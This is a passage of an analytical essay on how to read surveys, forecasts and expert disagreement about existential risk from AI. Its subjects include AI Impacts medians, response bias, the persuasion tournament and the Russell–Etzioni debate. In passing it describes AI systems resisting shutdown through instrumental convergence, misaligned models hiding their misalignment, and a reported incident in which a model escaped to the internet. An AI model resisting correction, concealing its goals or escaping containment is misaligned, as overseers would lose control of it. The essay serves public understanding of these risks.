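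In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, makes the more basic objection that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. This effect could plausibly explain the lower answers. Someone who has never considered the matter might write 5% because 0% sounds overconfident, and would then count among the half of respondents who gave 5% or more. The effect is a less convincing explanation for answers of 10% or more, which between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave for an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

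In the same survey, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Quoting only the 68% or only the extinction figures can therefore misrepresent how worried researchers are.

The medians also stayed at 5% and 10% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. If researchers thought an earlier arrival left less time to prepare, as Russell's argument about lead time implies, one might expect their estimates of the danger to have risen. Perhaps many of them had in mind a danger that did not depend on the date, or perhaps their estimates were too rough to reflect the change.

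### A median is not a consensus

In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The median was 10% for the question about inability to control AI, but 5% for the more general question. Both questions also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so neither median is an estimate of the chance that everyone will die.

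A figure like Scher's 10% can also be mistaken for a consensus. Suppose five researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 10%, 40% and 90%. Their median is 10%, but only one of them gave that answer, while two said 1% or less and two said 40% or more. Their average is 28% because the high answers pull it up.

The real answers are spread out in a similar way, though less widely. In 2023 AI Impacts asked a third group about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but the average was 14.4% because a minority gave very high probabilities. A government that planned for "the experts' 5%" would be using a number that many experts think is far too high and many others think is far too low. The median is useful for answering Sofge because it shows that a typical respondent does not put the risk at zero, but it shows little about how much respondents disagree.

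### Who answers, and whom the surveys invite

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not reply. If people worried about AI were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate how common worry is. AI Impacts tried to limit this by saying little in its invitation about the survey's questions, but it cannot know how those who did not reply would have answered.

It is possible to work out how much difference this could make. Suppose a share s of respondents gave 5% or more, and researchers who hold that view were k times as likely to reply as the rest. The true share among everyone invited would then be

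s / (s + k(1 − s)).

With s at one half, and people who hold the view twice as likely to reply, the true share is a third. If they were three times as likely to reply, it is a quarter. There is also a floor. About 15% of those invited replied and half of them gave 5% or more, so even if every silent researcher would have given a lower figure, 7.5% of the people invited would still hold the view. This is an absurdly pessimistic assumption, and it is roughly what it would take to rescue the claim in Popular Science that extremely concerned researchers were an "extreme minority". (A person who gives 5% is not necessarily extremely concerned, so the magazine could still be right about the strongest worriers.)

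The bias could also run the other way. Researchers who work on safety may be busier or more tired of surveys than their colleagues, and some skeptics may reply because the questions annoy them. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger.

Survey results also depend on who is invited. AAAI fellows are senior AI researchers, while authors at large conferences include many doctoral students. Neither group is the same as the engineers who build the most advanced models, so "AI researchers" may refer to different people in different headlines.

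A survey from February 2026 shows how much the choice of respondents can affect the results. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the average was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

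The safety leaders' median of 25% is not directly comparable with the AI Impacts figures, which are several times lower, although the two are sometimes set side by side. The organisers point out that people attend such a meeting because they have already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work, so the median is not a finding about AI researchers. It is also not the probability that AI kills everyone, because the question did not mention AI and respondents had various outcomes in mind. One thought that full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and was mostly worried about indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.

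The organisers also asked attendees whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, mainly because of respondents who expected AGI later than 2032. Takeover by people using AI, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, with 43 of the 59 wanting more effort on it. Respondents were judging how to change the current allocation, so the negative score for misaligned AI doesn't mean they thought it unimportant. But the scores do suggest that some of the disempowerment they feared would come from other people.

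### Does knowing about AI safety go with concern about it?

The surveys so far show what researchers believe but not why. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people about their reasons. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom he found through a fellowship programme that also funded his work.

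Field asked people whether they agreed with statements he had drawn from interviews with AI researchers. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI were generally overstated, and 42% that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

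77% and 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks were overstated, assuming the same people answered both questions. The two views are compatible, since a doctor can think that newspapers exaggerate a disease and still want other doctors to watch for it. But a journalist who cited only one of the figures could report that experts dismiss the risk or that they take it seriously, depending on which figure it was.

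Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main objective. Russell's warning that a machine might resist being turned off is based on this idea. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that idea, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

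Field suggests on this basis that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Only about 25 people knew about scalable oversight, so the 15% of them who trusted the off switch were about four people. Many of those 25 were probably safety researchers, who had chosen their careers because they were worried. Worry may lead people to read about AI safety at least as often as the reverse.

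Field also ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four texts, including an excerpt in which Russell explains the danger and a Wired article that does not mention existential risk. Participants were slightly more concerned afterwards on average, but the change was too small for Field to conclude that the reading had caused it, and very different texts had similar effects. If ignorance were the main source of skepticism, a clear explanation should have reduced it more, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

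A skeptic could use Field's argument against the most concerned respondents. They knew slightly less than others about the mathematics and engineering of machine learning, so their concern might come from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work.

### The researchers who disagree

Yann LeCun is still the best-known dissenter among leading AI researchers. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, according to Field. One of his main reasons is that machines have no reason to develop a drive for self-preservation unless engineers build it in. Russell answers that nobody has to build it in, because almost any other objective would give a machine that drive.

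Researchers across the field disagree about this. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, while 37% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own. LeCun's estimate of the risk is unusually low, but many of his colleagues accept his reason for it. In his reply, Russell also assumes that the machine pursues an objective consistently over time and understands that people might stop it. A researcher who expects AI to remain a tool can reject those assumptions without misunderstanding him.

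Some of Field's respondents gave other grounds for doubt. One thought that language models lacked motives of their own and the depth of reasoning needed to produce new knowledge. Another complained of people who extend a trend on a graph as if nothing could interrupt it. A third thought the real catastrophe would be slow, as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons damaged society. AI systems now produce new mathematics, which weakens the first respondent's doubt about reasoning but doesn't show whether they have motives. The third respondent accepts the risk of catastrophe and doubts only the version in which a machine escapes control.

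LeCun has moved in a similar direction, or at least shifted his emphasis that way. In November 2026, TVW quoted him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate all the information people receive. He still thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. Most of the safety leaders at the February summit would disagree, but they too wanted more work on the danger of a few people using AI to control everyone else.

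## Does building AI make someone a good judge of its dangers?

AI researchers' beliefs about the danger should influence other people only if researchers are good at judging it. Many skeptics assumed that they were and attributed the alarm to ignorance. Oren Etzioni compared Musk and Hawking to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms, and said that when people do not know what a new technology will do to them, "our fearful minds fill in the details". Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) said there was no particular reason to give Hawking's and Musk's views much credence, since neither was an expert in AI, but it treated the views of Russell, who is one, with respect.

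Russell calls Etzioni's remark a "classic ad hominem" and adds that it fails even when taken at face value. Hawking knew how to reason scientifically, and Musk had supervised and invested in AI projects. Russell thinks it would be even less plausible to call Gates, Turing, Good, Wiener or Minsky unqualified.

### Arguments and testimony

Whether Etzioni's remark is an ad hominem depends on whether Hawking had given an argument or only his opinion. The 2014 article that Hawking wrote with Russell contained an argument, and its merit doesn't depend on who wrote it. But people who heard only that Hawking feared the end of the human race had to rely on his word, and it is fair to ask how far to trust a physicist's word about AI. Etzioni answered that question badly, because he guessed at Hawking's state of mind and didn't identify any mistake Hawking had made.

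Russell's list of names refutes the claim that only the ignorant worry about AI, because one well-informed worrier is enough to do that. The list is weaker evidence that the worry is correct. Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, so neither saw anything like a modern AI system, and Minsky's 1967 prediction of how soon researchers would create AI was badly wrong.

Turing cited an older source, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which people ban machines to avoid creating their own successors. Butler knew nothing about building AI, so people who worry about AI cannot claim that engineers discovered the original idea. Skeptics who attribute the worry to technical ignorance still have to name the technical fact that would remove it.

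### What a good judge would need to know

At least four kinds of knowledge help in judging whether AI could cause a catastrophe: how engineers build AI systems, how such systems fail, how companies, armies and governments take up a new technology, and how to put sensible probabilities on unprecedented events. People who build AI have the first, and their work teaches them a good deal about ordinary failures, but not much about institutions or forecasting. When LeCun compared AI with jet airliners, for instance, he was making a claim about how an industry learns from accidents, and a historian of aviation might be a better authority on that.

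Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who co-wrote the survey of skeptical arguments discussed earlier, argued in 2021 that most AI researchers are not AI safety researchers. They specialise in a branch such as computer vision, and he compared them to experts on cement, whose knowledge does not make them experts on where to put a building's emergency exits. He applied the same standard to outsiders, writing that people ignore lawyers' opinions about cancer but welcome the opinions of psychologists and web developers about AI.

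The cement analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks that building AI is enough to qualify someone to judge its dangers, but it is less helpful in identifying the right experts. People who decide where exits go can learn from thousands of fires, whereas nobody has yet studied a superintelligence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes two senses of expertise. In the strong sense, an expert knows many truths about a field's main questions and can work out the answers to new ones. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and what prominent people in the field make of it. AI safety researchers are clearly experts in the weaker sense. Nobody can yet check whether they or the skeptics are experts in the strong sense on whether AI will escape human control.

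Yampolskiy also defines skeptics as people who reject the scientific consensus of the AI safety community. But many members of that community, like the people at the February summit, joined because they were already worried. He cites open letters signed by thousands of "leading practitioners" as evidence of a wider consensus, but many of those practitioners would presumably lack the relevant expertise by his own test.

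### Choosing between Russell and Etzioni

Goldman's paper is about a layperson who hears two experts disagree and doesn't know enough to judge the matter directly. He lists five kinds of evidence that such a person might use:

1. the arguments that each expert gives, and their replies to each other;
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. what third parties think of their expertise, including the credentials they have awarded;
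4. each expert's interests and biases;
5. each expert's track record.

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policymakers nearly the same list. Etzioni and Russell are a good test case because they argued publicly about Etzioni's poll in 2016.

Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a layperson cannot check. But a layperson may notice that one expert keeps answering the other's points while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He puts much less trust in quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

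Allan Dafoe and Russell's main objection to the poll was that it asked about dates and not about danger, which anyone could check by reading its one question. Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions often overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Bostrom expects a jubilant future if people succeed in controlling AI, and that engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting about cheap electricity. Etzioni's published response rebutted neither the objection nor this reply. Russell later added that accidents can destroy the benefits. For example, from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl.

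Russell therefore did better in the argument. But Etzioni's response was a short, conciliatory note, so its omissions are weak evidence against him. The exchange was also mostly about how to read a poll, and skill at that doesn't show who better understands whether a capable machine would resist correction.

Counting the experts on each side is harder than it looks. One expert's belief in a claim H is evidence for H to the extent that

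P(expert believes H, if H is true) / P(expert believes H, if H is false)

is greater than 1. For a second expert, the same ratio has to take account of what the first one believes. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower would agree with the guru whether or not the guru was right, so the ratio is 1, and a thousand such followers add nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about opinions that are not independent does not hold in general. Followers might, for example, have chosen their guru because they could tell that he knew the subject, and then the size of his following would be some evidence for what he teaches.

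In the surveys described earlier, neither man's view has a majority worth citing. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award (Hinton and Bengio) warn of the danger and one (LeCun) dismisses it. It treats this division as a sign that the field is at an early stage, more like alchemy than a mature science. That seems right, but confident predictions from an immature field, including the one in the book's title, deserve little trust.

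Russell, the textbook author, and Etzioni, the head of a research institute, have similar credentials. Etzioni had also co-written a 1994 paper on keeping software agents from doing harm, and Yampolskiy counts him as an early leader in AI safety, so his expertise isn't limited to building AI. Both men also have roughly equal interests at stake. Etzioni's field benefits from public goodwill, while Russell directs a research centre devoted to the problem he warns about and by 2019 had a book to sell.

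Etzioni's track record includes claims that events could test, and his use of school science tests looks weaker now than it did when he made the argument. Russell has mostly avoided giving dates, which has kept him from making some mistakes but leaves a layperson little to check. Overall, Goldman's list gives some reason to trust how Russell handles evidence, but little reason to prefer his view of the danger.

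### Testing forecasters on questions with answers

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that expertise helps much under uncertainty. He cites evidence that experts have nearly the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their uncertain judgements are not significantly more likely to be true. The Forecasting Research Institute began a relevant test in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on particular risks, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over about four months. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

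In a forecasting tournament, the median domain expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Press reports sometimes present one of these figures as the result of the whole tournament. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions only the 3% figure, and The Irish Times mentions only the 0.38%.

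Nobody can score those two estimates yet, but participants also answered short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were almost equally accurate overall. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Mizrahi's evidence. But individual forecasters did not beat a formula that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend.

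Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
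| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. This favours the experts, but less than four independent results would, because the same surprise about language models probably explains all four. The experts' optimism about technology also misled them elsewhere. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

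The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, so neither side can use the accuracy scores to show that better forecasters share its view of the danger. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

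Some people concerned about AI's dangers have good records of forecasting its progress. The AI Futures Project reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 people who forecast AI developments for 2025, though these results cover only staff who agreed to publish their names. Each of the three did worst, relative to other forecasters, on a question where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

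Estimates of the risk depend heavily on how fast AI advances. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. So people who gave a low estimate because they expected slow progress would have reason to raise it if AI advanced faster than that.

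A low estimate can also depend on protections that do not exist yet. Some panel members doubted that a catastrophe would reach that size because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A skeptic who cites their estimates as a reason not to make such rules would be arguing against one of the reasons the estimates were low.

### Asking AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a project in which AI models estimate the danger from AI. Every week, several leading models each search the web, read what they find, and submit probabilities with a short explanation and a list of key sources (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). People can therefore see how the estimates respond to events. In the early results, which the economist Tim Harford reported in the Financial Times, the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people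 at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These figures are in the same range as the human panel's 0.3% and 2% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

Harford points out that the project has the advantage of also covering smaller harms, such as the loss of a thousand lives. People can observe whether those happen and learn something about the larger risks. Human forecasters expect such evidence. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

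Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Models tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Most questions about AI disaster are conditional, since the answers depend on what governments and companies do.

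The models' agreement with human forecasters may also be only partly independent, like the followers' agreement with their guru in Goldman's example, because the models learned from human writing and look up more of it before they answer. And if some models were misaligned and able to hide it, their estimates would be least trustworthy in the situation people most want to know about.

### Numbers without a method

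Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026) that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk because it has data on thousands of similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no such reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor say past animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters without relevant data can sometimes use a reliable model of how things work, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. Nobody has such a model of AI and society, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which may be no more than a guess.

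They object to using these particular numbers to justify public policy, but not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. A government that restricts the release of AI models takes something away from people who would have used them. It owes those people an explanation they could accept, and a number based on intuition doesn't provide one.

The tournament supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the main point, since forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with their views of the long-term risk. Some people who are worried about the risk admit that it is hard to estimate. Hinton told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The numbers also get less reliable as people repeat them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that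 he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, but The Irish Times presented this as a forecast for 2030.

However, a government still has to make decisions about AI even if it declines to estimate the risk. Suppose a safety rule is justified on cost-benefit grounds only if the chance of extinction is above 1%. The rule would be justified on the domain experts' estimate of 3% but not on the superforecasters' 0.38%. A government that accepts neither estimate will still either adopt the rule or not, and to justify either choice it has to assume that the chance is on a particular side of 1%, even if it never states a number.

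Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that governments don't have to decide this way. Governments could choose measures that help across a wide range of probabilities, or leave people free until someone gives a good reason to restrict them. These are sensible rules, but the first won't settle cases where protecting against superintelligence makes another danger worse. The second settles them by deciding in advance that the people who want restrictions must justify them.

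Harford instead complains that an accurate forecast can still be useless. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether mainframes or laptops would meet it. A p(doom) has the same weakness because it doesn't distinguish between AI escaping control and a dictator using it, which call for different protections.

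### How the argument changed sides

Scott Alexander recalls in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that when he became interested in the danger around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, people demanded real experts in the field instead. By 2026 plenty of those experts were concerned, and people worried about AI were arguing from authority themselves. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned of extinction, and Hubinger followed with his estimate. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight that when the experts themselves were saying this, a person would have to be a "moron" not to listen.

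The science writer Philip Ball (2026) took the opposite view in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, claiming that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but complains that journalists did not press them. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face, a story Ball says he could have made up himself. Ball also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

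Ball is right that Coxon's answer used no inside knowledge. An insider's word deserves more weight than an outsider's when it draws on something outsiders can't see, such as tests of unreleased models. Without that, Coxon's former job added little to his answer, but this doesn't show that the job made him less reliable. Ball also mentions Hinton's claims about AI consciousness, which he says dismay cognitive scientists, and the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. These are good reasons not to treat a Nobel prize as proof of expertise on every subject, but they don't concern AI's dangers.

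Ball relies on experts too. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explains that the Hugging Face break-in was possible because OpenAI had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. He can do this consistently if he objects to relying on AI industry insiders rather than on experts. But then he has to discount calm insiders as well as alarmed ones, including David Kenny when he ran Watson for IBM and LeCun during his years at Meta.

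People worried about AI risk who use the cement analogy to dismiss skeptical engineers cannot then cite alarmed engineers merely because they are engineers. They can cite Hubinger because he works on safety, but a long list of worried employees is not enough on its own.

### Money on both sides

Yampolskiy calls the conflict of interest among AI developers "unquestionable". Their careers, funding and stock options depend on developing AI without obstruction, and he compares them with tobacco companies that told the public for years that cigarettes were safe. The ratio used above for counting experts also applies here. A company's press office would call its product safe whether or not it was, so that claim is almost no evidence of safety.

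People can also profit from raising alarm about AI. Safety researchers receive salaries and grants to work on the danger, authors sell books about it, and a large company might gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Even essays on how to weigh the experts can have sponsors. Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers, paid to advertise in one that the commentator Richard Hanania wrote in 2026 for readers unsure what to make of p(doom).

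When an employee who owns shares in an AI company warns about its products, it is hard to tell whether the warning serves their financial interest. It might bring regulation and lower the value of the shares, or it might raise their value by convincing investors that the technology is powerful (the next section takes up that suspicion). Resigning more clearly goes against a person's financial interest. Coxon and Hinton both gave up their jobs, although Hinton also cited his age. Their resignations are good evidence that both men meant what they said, though they could still be wrong.

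Some employees may also have been worried before they joined, especially at a company known for its concern about safety. It would be useful to know which employees became worried only afterwards, and why.

### Accepting a risk for other people

Even if every expert agreed that the chance of extinction was 3%, they would not have shown whether that risk is acceptable. An engineer can estimate how likely a dam is to fail, but the people who live below it should have a say in how much risk is acceptable.

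Governments and regulators already set limits of this kind. Many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, according to IDM, which reports on a panel of 272 experts consulted by MIT researchers. The panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, though it counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction. More knowledge might improve these estimates, but the 10% limit is a judgement about what risks people should have to accept, and knowing how to build AI gives nobody special authority to make it.

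Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. She compared technology executives to bankers in the 2008 financial crisis, saying the executives are gambling with other people's lives more than their own. Véliz doubts forecasts of doom and thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth, so her complaint does not depend on a high p(doom). Someone who builds AI and sincerely puts the risk at 0.4% might be correct and still have no right to accept that risk for everyone else.

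Narayanan and Kapoor say that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A similar principle poses a problem for AI companies, which may be exposing everyone to a danger because of their own controversial belief that the danger is acceptably small. They could reply that drivers also impose risks on strangers without asking, but legislatures decide who may drive and how fast, and insurers can measure the risk from accident records.

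## Is concern about AI, or its dismissal, a matter of group loyalty?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Much of the response was about Coxon himself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, noticed people "apparently on the right" portraying him as a Democratic operative. The technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, attributed such warnings to the industry's wish to make money. Neither claim has any bearing on whether an AI system could kill everyone.

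People have explained away the worry this way for more than a decade, and some of those who worry have explained away skepticism the same way. Such an explanation may be true, but what that would imply is a separate question.

### Luddites and opponents of AI

Oren Etzioni compared Musk and Hawking to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation gave "alarmists" about AI its Luddite Award for 2015. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said that he did not think either man was personally a Luddite, but that they had encouraged a neo-Luddite mood. His complaint is about the effect of their words, so it could be fair even if they were right about AI.

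The Luddites are a bad example of people fearing what they do not understand. They were skilled English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s because employers were using them to cut wages, and they were largely right about what the machines would do to their trade. The story about the shoes is probably a legend told to explain the word "sabotage".

Russell replies that nobody would accuse nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out that a fission reaction needs controlling. The analogy suits Russell, who works on AI and wants to replace its present design with a safer one. It is less suited to people who want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because they are more like someone who wants the power station closed. They may have excellent reasons, but they can't rely on the engineer's reputation for supporting the technology.

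The accusation of tribalism contains a better argument, which rests on the record of past technology panics. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* recalls the scribes who destroyed early printing presses and the newspapers that warned about radio, and calls that record "not encouraging". If most past alarms were false, people should start with a low estimate that a new one is true. This reasoning needs no claim about anybody's psychology, but the estimate depends on which cases are counted. Public-health scientists warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, and two chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Both warnings were right, and nobody now calls them panics. The record therefore provides at most a starting estimate, and people still have to examine the particular technology.

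Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, put the accusation differently during a dispute with Musk, saying that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell asks in reply whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He adds that if AI promised no benefits, nobody would be working towards human-level AI and there would be nothing to fear. He also argues that if people fail to deal with the risks, there will be no benefits.

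Russell is right that a person can both expect great things of AI and fear it because it will be very capable. His claim that unmanaged risks would leave no benefits is true of extinction, but a smaller disaster might leave some, such as safer cars. His reply also doesn't answer one version of Zuckerberg's remark. If AI will prevent deaths, then slowing it down means that some people will die whom it would have saved, and those who propose to slow it down should say how many such deaths they would accept. A person can raise this question without deciding who is for AI and who is against it.

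### The comparison with a cult

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made the most careful version of the comparison with religion in a 2016 talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He separated "inside" arguments, about whether the case for fearing superintelligence is correct, from "outside" arguments, about the people who believe it and what the belief does to them. He imagined strangers in robes and beads arriving from a remote compound with an argument that the listener cannot fault. Most people would refuse to join them, and Cegłowski thought they would be right to. He saw similar warning signs in the worry about AI: a predicted apocalypse, hopes of eternal life, and a small group of clever people who believe that humanity's fate depends on them.

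This is a sensible way to treat an argument one cannot check, because clever people can make a bad argument very hard to fault. But judging an argument by its proponents' robes is a substitute for checking it, and matters less as more people without robes examine the argument. Cegłowski also made inside arguments, one of which was that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, so greater intelligence does not automatically bring control. Humans as a species control cats rather well, but the example, unlike the robes, gives an opponent something to answer.

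Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, published a more historical version of this argument in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope that technology will transform human beings, or try to work out how to do the most good over very long periods. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' roots to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements inspired both the race to build AGI and the fear of it, so their criticism applies to the people building AGI at least as much as to those worried about it.

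A history like this may explain where the money and enthusiasm came from, but it cannot show that AGI would be harmless, and Gebru and Torres do not say that it would be. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that engineers should instead build systems with a defined purpose. The strength of that argument does not depend on the movements' history, and some of the people they criticise would accept much of it.

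The psychologist Steven Pinker criticized both the group ties and the reasoning of people who discuss an existential threat from AI, in a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen posted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He said they share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Anyone can check their arguments for the habit, whoever they associate with. Pinker described it as starting from a couple of assumptions and building a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another.

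A chain of that sort is less likely to hold than any single step in it. If a conclusion needs six steps, and each is 80% likely provided the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If each is 50% likely, the chance is below 2%. People worried about AI can answer that some of the steps are nearly certain, or that several different chains lead to catastrophe, so one failed step would not rule it out. A 26% chance of catastrophe would also be terrifying. To settle the disagreement, the two sides would have to estimate how likely each step is, and knowing who belongs to which group would not help them do that.

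Group membership does matter when the number of people who hold a view is used as evidence for it, because people who took the view from one another add little evidence, like the followers of Goldman's guru. This applies to much of today's worry about AI, but not to that of Turing or Wiener, who died before the rationalist and effective altruist movements existed.

### Hype and regulatory capture

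In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball accuses technology companies of cultivating a myth of super-smart men who create things beyond anyone else's comprehension. In this myth, the danger of AI proves its makers' genius. Ball says the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves.

Ball's article presents the danger as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", which is hard to reconcile with its own examples. The people he names as having spread the warning earlier include Bostrom, who was at a university when he wrote his book, the physicist Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who come from a non-profit institute with no AI model to sell. Ball has a stronger case about the industry's role in how much attention the warning gets now, since Bostrom's book was already twelve years old when a resignation from Anthropic caused a panic.

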